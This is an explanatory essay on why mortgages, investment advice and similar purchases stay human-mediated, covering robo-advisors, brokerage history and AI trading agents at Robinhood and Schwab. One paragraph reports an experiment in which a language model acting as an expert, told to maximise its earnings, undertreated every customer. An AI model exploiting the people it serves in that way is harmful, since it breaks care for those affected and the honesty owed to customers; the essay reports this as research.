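# Why high-stakes consumer transactions stay human-mediated after automation becomes feasible

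## Human-mediated purchases and the reasons they might stay that way

A transaction is human-mediated when a person advises on it, approves it or carries it out for the customer, even if the firm uses software behind the scenes. Many people still borrow, invest and get medical care through an intermediary, such as a mortgage broker, loan officer, financial advisor or doctor, although software has been able to do a good part of this work for years. Robo-advisors, which choose and manage a client's investments by algorithm, emerged in the early 2010s. According to *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?*, a review of 16 such services by the investment research firm Morningstar, they have not replaced traditional advisors, though many observers expected them to. Many robo-advisors now sell hybrid advice, which combines an automated service with access to a human advisor.

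The deployment lag is the time between a task becoming technically automatable and most customers having it done without a person. Its length should depend on why a person is still involved. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule with one vote, but customers who simply like dealing with a broker may continue to do so however good the software gets. Forecasting the lag requires knowing which cause applies, and the possible causes are easy to confuse.

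### What makes a purchase high-stakes

A high-stakes consumer transaction, such as a mortgage, is large for the household, rare, hard to reverse and hard to judge. The last of these features is the least obvious. Campbell, Jackson and colleagues point out in *Consumer Financial Protection* that people choose a mortgage or a retirement portfolio only a few times, that the results can take decades to arrive, and that luck heavily affects them. Asking the neighbours is little help, because the same shocks tend to hit everyone at once and many people avoid talking about money. Mistakes can be large. In US survey data from the late 1990s and early 2000s, 12 to 14 percent of households were paying mortgage rates more than two percentage points above the going rate, and the share passed 25 percent in 2003, after rates fell steeply.

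Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after buying it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts such services with more familiar purchases. A driver knows what petrol is before buying it, a shopper can inspect clothes in the store, and a drinker learns about a wine by drinking it, but a car mechanic's customer may never learn whether the car needed the repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the problem to the diagnosis. The seller finds out what the customer needs and then sells it to them, and can use that knowledge to serve the customer or to cheat. A dishonest expert can do too little, do too much, or charge for work never done.

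Investment advice is hard to judge by its results, because a sensible portfolio can lose a tenth of its value in a year while a reckless one gains. Buyers therefore have to go by something else, perhaps a licence, a reputation, the right to complain to someone, or the adviser's manner in person.

### Doing, advising and answering for it

Execution means carrying out a choice the customer has already made, such as placing a trade. Advice means recommending what this particular customer should choose. Firms can sell the two separately. In an execution-only sale, the customer receives no regulated advice. NerdWallet's *What Will a Financial Advisor Cost You?* describes "advice-only" advisors, who make recommendations and leave the client to act on them. Responsibility is separate from both, and means having to answer for the outcome if the choice was bad or someone mishandled the order.

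People seem more willing to hand over some parts of a purchase than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks an AI agent might take on, in areas including personal finance and physical health. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. The scenarios were hypothetical, with no money at risk, but the answers suggest that a transaction shouldn't be treated as something software takes over either entirely or not at all.

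"Automated" can also be confusing because it can mean that software can do a task, that a firm lawfully offers the software to the public, or that customers choose it. Each can be true without the next. The AI developer Anthropic includes part of this distinction in a measure called observed exposure, which identifies, among the tasks that language models could speed up, those that already show automated use at work. Actual use can be low because of a failure at any of the three stages. For example, if no firm offers automated mortgage approval in a state, we can't infer what borrowers there want from the lack of customers.

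### Four causes and a choice rule

Regulation keeps purchases human-mediated by removing the automated option or raising its cost before the customer chooses anything. A clear example is a rule that only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug.

A lack of trust here means that the customer expects the software to do worse than it really would. If the software really is worse than a person, that is a quality gap, and the customer's doubt is justified.

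Liability can keep a purchase human-mediated because customers and sellers both value having someone answerable. A customer might want a person to complain to, a firm to sue, or an advisor with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the client's interest). A firm that sells a purely automated decision may be solely responsible for claims that it could otherwise share with the professional who signed off. Liability comes from law, but it is distinct from regulation of what firms may sell because it determines who pays after something has gone wrong.

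Preference covers what is left, the wish for a person when quality and recourse are equal.

Where both options are lawful and on offer, the customer picks the human if

*quality gap + trust + liability + preference > price gap*

with every term in dollars per year. The trust term is really a measure of distrust, the extra amount by which the customer marks the software down. It can be negative, for someone who thinks more of the software than it deserves.

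Morningstar puts the median robo-advisor fee at 0.25 percent of assets a year and the usual human advisor's at about 1 percent (NerdWallet gives an average of 0.96 percent for 2026). On a hypothetical $200,000 portfolio, the robo-advisor costs $500 a year and the human $2,000, or $1,500 more. Suppose the client values the human's better work at $500, discounts the software by another $400 because they doubt it, and would pay $300 to have someone answerable and $400 for a person's company. These add up to $1,600, which is more than the extra $1,500, so the client hires the human. The $1,500 is the human premium, the extra cost a customer accepts to have a person involved.

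Removing any one of the four amounts brings the total below $1,500, and the client switches. Each cause is therefore necessary to keep the client, though none comes close to being enough alone. As a result, the question of what share of this client's decision was "due to trust" has no single answer, and a forecaster who assumed that all four causes had to disappear before the client moved would predict far too long a lag.

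The rule also shows why people with the same feelings make different choices. Betterment, a robo-advisor in Morningstar's review, charges 0.65 percent for a tier with access to a certified financial planner. On $200,000 that is $1,300, or $800 more than the plain service, and a client who mostly wants someone to call may find that tier enough. On $20,000, a human advisor charging 1 percent costs only $150 more than the plain service at 0.25 percent. Even a slight preference for a person would justify that, but few advisors want accounts that small. Morningstar cites research that only 7 percent of them focus on clients investing less than $100,000.

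Customers may also misjudge the price gap. A gap of $1,500 in the first year grows to about $56,000 after twenty years, assuming the 4 percent return before fees used in the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Advisors usually deduct the fee from the account, as NerdWallet notes, so the client never writes a cheque.

### Two rival explanations

The first rival explanation, already included in the rule, is that the software may not be as good. A robo-advisor that rebalances a portfolio perfectly does only part of an advisor's job. Morningstar found only two providers, Vanguard and Schwab, with built-in help on how to spend savings in retirement, and few that took account of assets held elsewhere when planning for a client's goal. It recommends human advisors for estate planning, insurance, and cases such as a trust for a disabled relative. A client who pays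 a human advisor 1 percent to meet these needs is paying for the service, not acting out of distrust or sentiment. This is the only term in the rule that better software reduces directly. If it explains most of why these purchases stay human-mediated, it was wrong to call the automation feasible.

The other rival explanation places the cause with sellers. NerdWallet reports that commissions typically run from 1 to 6 percent of the amount invested, which gives some advisors a reason to steer clients toward the products that pay them most. Sellers of automated services can also have interests that conflict with their clients'. Morningstar warns that some robo-advisors earn money by moving clients' uninvested cash into in-house accounts and keeping part of the yield, so the advertised 0.25 percent fee can understate the cost.

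Incentives can also keep a good product from appearing at all, even when nobody forbids it and no customer has turned it down. Campbell and colleagues consider a fixed-rate mortgage that refinances automatically whenever rates fall, sparing borrowers a decision that many of them get wrong. They explain that no lender could expect to profit from it, because sophisticated borrowers already refinance on time and get cheap loans thanks to less alert borrowers who overpay. A lender could try to educate the borrowers who overpay, but once educated they too would prefer the ordinary loan.

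### Evidence that would tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would move customers.

| Explanation | The informative change | What would follow if the explanation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Lawmakers repeal a rule that requires a person | Firms offer the automated version and customers take it up |
| Trust | Customers see sound evidence of how the software performs | Those who saw it switch more often |
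| Liability | An insurer or the firm covers losses from the software's errors | Customers switch, or firms start to offer it |
| Preference | Customers get identical advice and recourse, with and without a person | They pay more for the version with the person |
| Quality gap | Researchers compare people and software on the same cases | People get better results |
| Sellers' incentives | Sellers earn the same whichever option the customer picks | Human-mediated sales fall |

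A repeal can be a natural experiment, a change in rules or circumstances that lets researchers compare outcomes almost as if they had run a trial. It works best when one state changes its rule and a similar state doesn't. If nothing changes after a repeal, the result is harder to interpret, because firms may have stayed away for fear of lawsuits.

Trust and preference are the hardest pair to separate. Either could cause algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) also includes weaker forms, in which people lack clear evidence about which performs better. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) offers a model that separates the two causes. In it, a person judging a piece of work gains its quality minus a personal penalty, *c*, that depends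 on whether a human or an algorithm produced it. When information about quality is vague, the judge relies on prior beliefs about how able algorithms are, and those beliefs matter less as the information becomes more precise. Any bias that remains under perfect information is therefore *c*, a preference for people, while the part that fades came from beliefs about algorithms' ability.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested preference more cleanly by selling the same kind of product with and without a label. Participants stated what they would pay for simple computer games, some designed by people working with an AI and some by an AI alone. Buyers who didn't know a game's origin offered 6.8 cents more for the games designed by AI alone. Buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more. The gap between these two premiums is well within chance, so buyers showed no preference for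 games that people had helped design. The result has limited bearing on a purchase like a pension, because a dull game wastes only a minute and the buyer knows at once that it is dull.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of liability. Participants played customers with a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. They could approach one of four experts, who would learn its size, or take a small guaranteed payment instead. When experts were free to undertreat and overcharge, 66 percent of customers approached one if the experts were human, compared with 44 to 50 percent if they were language models. When a liability rule required experts to solve the problem, 77 to 78 percent approached one in both cases.

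The gap vanished, which suggests that recourse can substitute for trust in the machine. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of having someone to blame, because a rule that forces the expert to fix the problem also removes most of the reason to doubt the quality of the work. Some of the apparent distrust of AI was also an accurate judgment that the AI was a worse seller. Erlei had told the language model, a 2024 version of Claude, to maximise the expert's earnings, and without a rule it chose the cheap treatment every time, while most of the human experts were honest.

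### Money doctors

Professional fund managers lag the market by around 0.65 percentage points a year after fees, and investors who also pay a broker or advisor to pick the funds do even worse. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) proposes an influential theory that these clients use advisors because they are too anxious to take financial risk alone, rather than to earn higher returns. On this theory, they hire an advisor for much the same reason that patients keep a familiar doctor, even when the advice is generic.

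In the model an investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, which pays an expected extra return *R* with variance *σ*. How much the risk hurts depends on who manages the money. With a manager who charges fee *f* and leaves the investor with anxiety *a*, the investor puts

*x = (R − f) / (aσ)*

into the risky asset. Less anxiety means more risk and so, on average, more return. Investing alone, the investor feels unlimited anxiety and buys none. The authors concede that this is a strong assumption, and say their results need only that people take more risk with a manager than without.

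Two managers then compete on fees. If investors trusted both equally, competition would push the fee down to cost, which the model sets at zero. But half of them are calmer with one manager and half with the other, and they differ in how much a switch would upset them. The parameter *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures that spread, and the fee settles at

*f = (θ / (1 + θ)) × R/2*

With an extra return of 6 percent and *θ* at one half, the fee is 1 percent, about what human advisors charge. Under this formula, the fee doesn't depend on how anxious clients are in general. Managers can charge it because leaving them is uncomfortable.

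Clients in this model trail the market but still do better than if they had left their money in the bank, which is the main argument for treating the fee as the price of a service. Some evidence supports the mechanism. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study of retirement savers in which people who used an advisor held portfolios noticeably more exposed to the stock market than those of similar people who didn't. Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the idea in a laboratory, measuring a manager's trustworthiness by how much money the manager had returned in an earlier game. Investors took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy manager, even at a higher cost.

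In this theory, the trust that gets people to invest also protects advisors who pander to them. Advisors earn more when clients are excited about an investment, because excited clients invest more and accept a higher fee. Advisors in the model therefore go along with a fashion for hot stocks when they should be talking clients out of it.

"Trust" in *Money Doctors* is broader than the trust term in the choice rule. It comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, and the paper explicitly separates it from past performance. Publishing a robo-advisor's track record might therefore do little to reduce investors' trust in a human manager, and any of that trust that remains after such proof belongs under preference. But the equations don't require the manager to be human. *Money Doctors* counts whole families of mutual funds as money doctors, and a familiar firm that kept its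 clients calm with software could charge for that too.

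## Online brokerage and the split between trading and advice

For most of the twentieth century, small investors in the United States bought shares by speaking to a broker, who took the order and had often suggested it. Software has since taken over executing trades, but it has not taken over advice on a large scale. In October 2026, clients of Schwab, one of the largest US brokerages, averaged 10.57 million trades a day across 40.4 million accounts, and the firm charges nothing for stock trades placed online. It is also hiring more people to talk to clients.

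### From fixed commissions to free trades

Until 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged commissions from a common schedule and could not undercut one another. In the early 1970s, the commission on an order for 100 shares at $40 was roughly $60, or more than $300 in today's money. Customers paid the same commission whether or not they wanted the broker's advice.

The SEC ended fixed brokerage commissions on 1 May 1975. Large institutions got cheaper trades almost at once, while some full-service firms, including Merrill Lynch, raised their rates for small orders. This created an opening for discount brokers such as Schwab, whose staff took orders by telephone but gave no advice, often charging half the full-service price or less. Price competition thus separated trading from advice while people still handled both, and many customers stopped using an advisor long before they stopped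 placing orders by phone.

A customer placed the first retail order by home computer in 1983, on a system whose makers later founded E*Trade. Few households had a modem, and online trading stayed tiny until the web spread in the mid-1990s. Barber and Odean explain in *The Internet and the Investor* that the internet lowered both the fixed cost of running a brokerage and the marginal cost of serving a customer, so newcomers like E*Trade and Ameritrade could challenge much larger firms. Brokerage prices then fell quickly.

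| When | How the customer placed the order | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Any exchange member, fixed schedule | $60 for 100 shares at $40 |
| Late 1990s | Full-service broker | Often more than $100 |
| 1997 | Ameritrade, online | $8 |
| 1998 | Schwab, online | $29.95 |
| December 1999 | Merrill Lynch, online | $29.95 |
| Early 2019 | Schwab, online | $4.95 |
| October 2019 | Schwab, online | $0 |

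Merrill Lynch resisted online trading for several years. It had more than 14,000 brokers who lived on commissions, and in 1998 the head of its brokerage business publicly called do-it-yourself internet trading a serious threat to Americans' finances. He may have believed it, but the firm also stood to lose a great deal from $30 trades. In June 1999 Merrill announced that it would offer them anyway. Customers were leaving, and Schwab's market value had overtaken Merrill's a few months earlier. No rule had changed, and no new evidence about the safety of online trading had come out. Sellers' incentives had delayed online trading at one firm, but they couldn't keep it off the market while rivals were free to sell it.

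Robinhood, a brokerage built around a phone app, opened to the public with no commissions in 2015. Schwab followed in October 2019, and its main competitors matched it within days. Brokerages could afford this because they earn money in other ways, such as interest on clients' idle cash and, for some, payments from the trading firms they send orders to.

When Schwab cut its online price to zero, it kept charging $25 extra for orders placed through a broker. The customer gets the same shares either way, so the $25 is almost entirely a premium for dealing with a human. Few trades justify it. Under the choice rule, the quality gap is zero or favours the machine, and there is little to distrust. Execution is not a credence good, because the customer sees within seconds how many shares they bought and at what price.

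### What happened to the brokers

Employment in the business grew or held steady, depending on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 94,000 personal financial advisors in the United States in 2000 and more than 320,000 in 2024. Securities sales agents, a broader group that includes traders and investment bankers as well as stockbrokers, fell from about 370,000 in 2000 to 280,000 in 2004, after the dot-com crash, then rose to about 440,000 by 2018. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, had roughly 630,000 registered representatives in 2010 and about the same number in 2023. That figure includes anyone licensed to deal with customers for a brokerage, and many of them never work with retail clients.

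The number of advisors grew for reasons other than online trading. Household wealth rose enormously over the period, employers replaced pensions with retirement accounts that workers have to manage themselves, and some of the new advisors were former brokers with a new title. Still, the figures contradict the simple forecast that a profession shrinks once software can do the task it charges for. Brokers had included advice in the price of a trade, and they began charging for it separately when that price fell.

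Merrill's 1999 plan also included this change. Besides the $29.95 trades, it introduced an account with a yearly fee, starting at $1,500, that covered a broker's advice and unlimited trading. Such a fee is attractive for the firm. A broker who charges $100 a trade needs twenty trades a year to earn $2,000 from a client, and has a reason to suggest trades that the client doesn't need. A yearly fee of 1 percent on a $200,000 portfolio brings in the same $2,000 even if the client never trades, and it rises with the market.

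The new fee created a legal problem. Under a 1940 statute, brokers can give advice without registering as investment advisers if the advice is incidental to the brokerage and they receive no special compensation for it. A percentage of assets looks very much like special compensation. The SEC wrote an exemption for accounts that charged this fee, which lawyers nicknamed the Merrill Lynch rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2007. Firms then had to return these clients to commissions or move them to advisory accounts, which carry a fiduciary duty. Clients who moved to advisory accounts paid openly for a person's judgment and had a stronger legal claim against that person if the judgment was bad.

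### Investors who gave up the telephone

Cheap trades benefit only people who trade sensibly. In *Online Investors*, Barber and Odean (2002) studied 1,607 investors who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. The investors beat the market by more than 2 percent a year before switching. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and lagged the market by more than 3 percent a year. On a $100,000 portfolio, that is a difference of over $5,000 a year. An investor who saved $30 on each trade would need to make about 170 trades a year to offset that.

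Barber and Odean attributed the change to overconfidence, after finding that lower costs, faster execution and easier access did not explain it. Investors who have done well tend to credit their own skill, and having a lot of data and placing their own trades can add to their feeling that they know what they're doing.

The investors, who switched between 1992 and 1995, were not typical. According to *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2009), another publication of the same research, young, active male traders with high incomes and a taste for risky small growth stocks were the most likely to switch. Luck is a more serious problem, because people are most tempted to trade more after a good run, and a good run tends to end whatever technology they use. Some of the fall from 2 percent above the market to 3 percent below would probably have happened over the telephone as well. *Is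 Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*, a 1999 Motley Fool commentary, took the study to mean that the switch alone could turn very good investors into bad ones. It also reported that the researchers had matched the switchers with a comparison group, which accounts for changes in the market as a whole but removes the effect of luck only if that group had been equally lucky beforehand.

The investors in the study were customers of a discount brokerage, and the person who took their orders by telephone had not been advising them. The result therefore doesn't measure the effect of losing an advisor or the value of an advisor's recommendations. When these investors stopped trading by telephone, they lost a small delay and the need to say the order aloud to somebody. If those had helped them, that is an argument for friction, which software can also supply, for example with a waiting period.

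Customers didn't go back to trading by telephone after poor results like these either. They judged online brokerage by the trade itself, which they could easily check, rather than by their long-run returns.

### Why the law did not stand in the way

After 1975, brokerages could automate trade execution without any rule being repealed, because the main US duties to retail investors apply to recommendations. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires a broker who recommends a security or strategy to act in the retail customer's best interest, and the older suitability rule also applied to recommendations. If the customer chooses a stock unprompted, the brokerage does not have to assess whether the purchase is sensible. It must still be registered, keep records and seek a good price, but a program can meet those duties as well as a clerk can.

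Software may lawfully give advice too, as robo-advisors do, but a firm whose program recommends something takes on the duties and possible legal claims that come with a recommendation. In 2001 FINRA's predecessor explained that an online message was a recommendation if a customer would reasonably take it as a suggestion to buy or sell. The more closely a firm tailored the message to that customer, the more likely it was to qualify.

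Brokerages therefore have a reason to limit their AI tools to giving information rather than advice. Schwab says its Portfolio Insights feature summarizes how a client's portfolio moved that day, with news about up to five of the stocks most responsible and extracts from the firm's research. The client then decides alone how to respond.

### Robinhood's agents

The line between trading and advice is harder to maintain when software can choose trades as well as place them. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated account, where the agents could buy and sell shares without the customer approving each order (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*). That version suited people comfortable with setting up software. In September the firm announced agents inside its own app, aimed at everyone. In *Robinhood just rolled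 out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes watching a demonstration in which the user named an agent, picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed instructions in plain English, which could be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent follow a strategy overnight.

The Information put the number of Robinhood customers who had opened agentic accounts at just over 70,000 in early July. Robinhood (2026) reported more than 150,000 in September, and Finder, a comparison site, cites a later company figure of about 200,000, with over $1.6 billion in trades. That is quick growth for a product a few months old, but it is still under 1 percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers.

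Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, which would include looking up a price. Roberts reports the figure as transactions, but 30 million trades a day would come to 200 for every account and almost three times the daily total at Schwab.

By default, the customer must approve each trade the agent proposes, but can switch that requirement off at any time. Customer approval doesn't make the transaction human-mediated, because no intermediary reviews the trade. A customer who approves twenty suggestions a day may not check them closely. Under Robinhood's customer agreement, the approval setting may be unavailable at times during testing, its default may change without notice, and the customer is responsible for any trades placed meanwhile.

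The rest of the terms divide responsibility in the same way. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the firm does not supervise, recommend or audit the agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on a tip from a friend or the internet. That is easy to accept for the Ford order, but less convincing when an agent reads a customer's portfolio inside Robinhood's app and proposes a trade to suit it, which is close to the situation the 2001 guidance addressed. Roberts calls the legal position unclear. Lawmakers had already begun questioning the SEC about investor protection in July, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

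If Robinhood's view prevails, brokerages could remove humans from recommendations, as they did from trade execution, without a change in the law. Customers would also lose the recourse that usually comes with advice. Early users seem willing to accept that, but they may not be representative, since most investors in every age group told Vanguard in 2026 that they were uncomfortable with AI acting for them.

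### Schwab's assistant and its branches

Schwab has given its own AI assistant, Charley, a narrower job. Charley began reaching retail clients in October 2026. Almazora (2026), in *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*, reports that Charley answers spoken or typed questions about balances, transfers and tax documents, and can carry out some chores, such as adding a beneficiary. It can hand clients who need more help to a Schwab representative.

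Schwab is stricter with other companies' agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told a conference in October that the firm blocks agents that try to log in with a client's credentials (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). JPMorgan Chase blocks them too. Schwab does let clients trade through language models over connections it controls, but it does not let the models move money. Wurster said such trading was growing.

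Wurster said Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week, and he took this as a sign that few clients want to hand over their finances. The inference is weak, because clients who know that Schwab blocks agents have little reason to keep trying, and those who want one can open an account at Robinhood. Security is a good reason to keep clients' passwords from third-party software. But a brokerage that controls the connection also keeps the customer relationship, which investors evidently valued. Cohen notes that fear of Muse, Meta's personal agent, had cut Schwab's share price by more than 6 percent in one session.

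Schwab's staff still talk with many clients. An AI tool transcribes about 60,000 live client conversations a day, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab touts AI as its biggest growth lever at investor day*. That is about one for every 176 trades, though many of the conversations will have been about something else. In his *CEO's Note* of November 2026, Wurster wrote that the firm was opening more branches and hiring more financial consultants even as it launched Charley. A month earlier, he told Bloomberg in an interview published by Schwab (2026) that AI made staff more efficient but did not replace the power of a person, because money is an emotional topic.

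Schwab's spending on hiring makes the claim more credible, although an executive with branches to fill has an interest in making it. Schwab also expects AI to expand what it can sell. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the firm was already using AI in estate planning, was preparing to use it for tax, and told analysts that this work would eventually lead to new fee-based services.

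## Robo-advisors and what a human advisor adds to an automated portfolio

Robo-advisors decide what a client should own, a task that online brokers had left to people. The software is lawful and cheap, and its users tend to end up with better portfolios. Even so, the largest US service also gives its clients a human advisor. Because that firm matched advisors with clients almost at random, economists could estimate how much a good advisor adds when an algorithm already runs the portfolio.

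### From questionnaire to portfolio

*Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps in robo-advising. A client answers a questionnaire about their finances, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign the client to a risk category. Each category has a model portfolio of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually track an index. The software then invests new contributions and rebalances the portfolio, selling some of whatever has grown above its target percentage and buying whatever has fallen below. Some US services also sell investments at a loss when that would lower the client's tax bill. Betterment and Wealthfront were among the first firms to offer these services to the public, between about 2008 and 2012.

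Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services worked in much the same way, as Rossi and Utkus explain in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (2024). Its algorithm put each client on one of five glide paths, schedules that set the mix of stocks and bonds according to the client's tolerance for risk and the time left to reach a goal. Most clients were on two of the five. The algorithm reviewed the holdings every quarter and traded if they had drifted far from target. On balances below $5 million, Vanguard charged 0.30 percent a year, including the human advisor, which was only slightly more than the 0.25 percent median for robo-advisors.

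Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and joined Vanguard's service between 2015 and 2017. The share of their money in index funds rose from 46 to 81 percent and the share in international funds from 11 to 31 percent, while cash fell from 19 to 2 percent. The average running cost of their funds dropped from 0.23 to 0.10 percent a year, a saving of $260 on $200,000, which covers nearly half of Vanguard's fee. Expected returns fell slightly, but volatility fell by 15.8 percent, so the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility) rose by about 16 percent. Clients also spent around six fewer hours a year on their investments. Rossi and Utkus call these results descriptive rather than causal because people chose whether to join, but the algorithm itself made the changes to the portfolios. *Robo-advisers and Investor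 Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found similar improvements at a large German retail bank, where robo clients diversified more and paid lower fees but also took more risk.

The simplicity that keeps robo-advisors cheap also limits them. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) points out that most apply fairly fixed rules, which adapt poorly to changes in a client's life.

Services also differ in who has the final say. D'Acunto and Rossi's *Robo-Advising* classifies them by how far they personalize advice, how much discretion the client keeps, how involved the client is, and whether there is any human contact. Bianchi and Brière studied a French service that only made recommendations and sent alerts when a portfolio needed rebalancing. In a 2025 TSE interview, *Do robots make us better investors?*, Bianchi describes data on 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who looked at the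 service but declined it. Subscribers paid more attention to their savings, rebalanced more often and earned higher returns. A simulated version that rebalanced automatically did only marginally better. But investors were much less likely to follow the alerts when share prices were falling, which is when rebalancing matters most.

### The turn to hybrid advice

In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that robo-advisors would manage more than $10 trillion within a decade. Kiplinger's *For Your Money, Which is Better* cites a lower estimate by the research firm Cerulli, that robo-advisors' assets would grow from about $60 billion at the end of 2016 to $385 billion by 2021.

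By February 2019 five of the largest US services held about $188 billion between them. Most of this apparent progress towards Cerulli's figure came from Vanguard's hybrid service, which held $115 billion, more than all other robo-advisors combined. Betterment had $16 billion and Wealthfront $11 billion. Betterment had grown to about $65 billion in 2025, and Wealthfront has grown to about $88 billion, roughly half of it in cash accounts rather than portfolios. Even with Vanguard included, the leading US services hold hundreds of billions of dollars, a small fraction of what Deloitte expected.

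Robo-advisors that had started without human advisors began to add them in 2017. Malavika (2017) reported in *Robo providers moving to hybrid* that Betterment was offering phone calls with certified financial planners to investors with more than $100,000, and that Schwab had combined its automated service with human advisors. Later that year, according to Quartz, Betterment let any client text an advisor and expect a reply in about 24 hours. Firms rationed the more expensive forms of human advice by account size. At Personal Capital, another early hybrid, clients with $1 million or more got a senior certified planner, while some smaller clients worked with associates (InvestmentNews' *A human touch in a digital world*).

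Ludwig (2020), in *The myth of full automation*, studied several robo-advice firms and found that human involvement was still crucial, even though software had automated some work that economists once thought only people could do. Clients also seemed to want a mix of software and human advice. In a 2021 Accenture survey cited by Institutional Investor, 17 percent of respondents preferred wholly digital advice, 17 percent wholly personal advice, and the rest some of each.

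The popularity of hybrids doesn't show whether clients strongly or only mildly prefer having a human advisor, because the advisor can add little to the price. On a $200,000 portfolio, Vanguard's hybrid cost only $100 a year more than the median robo-advisor.

### Why large firms gave up their robo-advisors

Several big financial companies opened or bought robo-advisors and later abandoned them. BlackRock bought FutureAdvisor in 2015 and sold its consumer accounts in 2023. Goldman Sachs launched Marcus Invest in 2021 and transferred its accounts to Betterment in 2024. JPMorgan Chase closed its US automated service the same year. UBS agreed in January 2022 to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion but called off the deal that September.

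Small accounts are hard to profit from even when people want them, so weak demand is not the only possible explanation. At an annual fee of 0.25 percent, a $20,000 account brings in $50 a year. If winning the client took, say, $300 of advertising, the firm would need six years of fees to recover that, before paying for staff or compliance. Vanguard's average hybrid client, by contrast, had about $758,000 in the service, worth about $2,275 a year in fees, and had already been a Vanguard customer for almost 14 years.

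Goldman's exit fits this explanation. Goldman was pulling back from consumer finance in general, and Betterment was willing to take the accounts because a firm that already runs a large platform can add clients cheaply. Advertising costs explain less at JPMorgan, which already had tens of millions of retail customers. Perhaps few of them were interested. JPMorgan also employs thousands of human advisors, who bring in more revenue per client than a robo-advisor can, so the sellers' incentives described earlier may have played a part. But the bank kept running Nutmeg, a British robo-advisor it bought in 2021, so it didn't abandon the idea everywhere. The closures are better evidence that a quarter of a percent is a thin margin on small accounts than that investors insist on a human advisor.

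### Advisors matched by calendar

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 2014 to 2018 to study what human advisors add to a service in which an algorithm manages the portfolios. The paper describes the service only as a large US hybrid robo-advisor, but an earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies it as Vanguard's.

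New clients gave their details to the algorithm, which drew up a financial plan and a portfolio. They then had to book a call with a human advisor, who explained the plan, completed the enrolment and remained available afterwards for advice, including on tax and debt. Vanguard chose the advisor by comparing calendars and balancing workloads, without considering how good the advisor was or what the client was like. Greig and colleagues checked this on almost 50,000 clients and found that those who got better and worse advisors had similar wealth, holdings and past returns. There were small differences in age and sex, but adjusting for them barely changed the results.

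The choice of advisor had no significant effect on a client's portfolio or returns, so investment results did not explain any difference in how well advisors kept their clients.

Because the algorithm produced the returns, Greig and colleagues measured how good an advisor was by the share of clients who stayed. They calculated a separate, leave-one-out score for every client, based only on the advisor's other clients. A simple average would have been circular, because a client who quits lowers the advisor's score and then counts as evidence that low-scoring advisors lose clients. If 95 of an advisor's 100 clients stayed, the score for each of the five who left is 95 out of 99. The study classed advisors above the median as high-retention and the rest as low-retention.

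| | Low-retention advisor | High-retention advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 86.8% | 90.6% |
| Clients quitting per year | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Clients quitting per month, if average returns so far were positive | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Clients quitting per month, if average returns so far were negative | 0.62% | 0.43% |
| Meetings with the advisor, minutes per year | 115 | 133 |
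| Time on the service's website, minutes per year | 467 | 401 |

Most clients stayed, regardless of which advisor they had. Clients of low-retention advisors quit more often than other clients, and the gap widened after losses, when quitting rose by about 40 percent among them and 30 percent among the others.

High-retention advisors spent 18 more minutes a year with each client, nearly all of it in meetings the advisor had set up. They did this in ordinary times, while low-retention advisors became more active after markets had fallen, which seems to have been too late. In exit interviews, clients leaving low-retention advisors were more likely to say they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those leaving high-retention advisors more often mentioned cost or performance. The extra meetings may not be why clients stayed. Vanguard assigned advisors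 almost at random, but the advisors decided how often to call, and those who called more may also have been warmer or better at explaining things.

### Putting a value on the advisor

Greig and colleagues converted quit rates into monetary values by modeling a client who decides every month whether to stay or leave for good. A client who stays gets the extra return the service earns over what the client would earn alone, which the client can only estimate. The client also gets an ongoing benefit, *u*, that doesn't depend on returns. This might be useful tax advice, relief from a dislike of algorithms, or the comfort of having someone look after things, much like the reassurance in *Money Doctors*. Advisors can raise *u* and make clients surer of their return estimates.

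The client starts with an estimate, *m*, of the extra monthly return and revises it after seeing each month's actual result, *r*:

*new m = m + (r − m) / (n + 1)*

Here *n* is the client's confidence, expressed as an equivalent number of months of performance data. A confident client has a high *n* and hardly reacts to one bad month.

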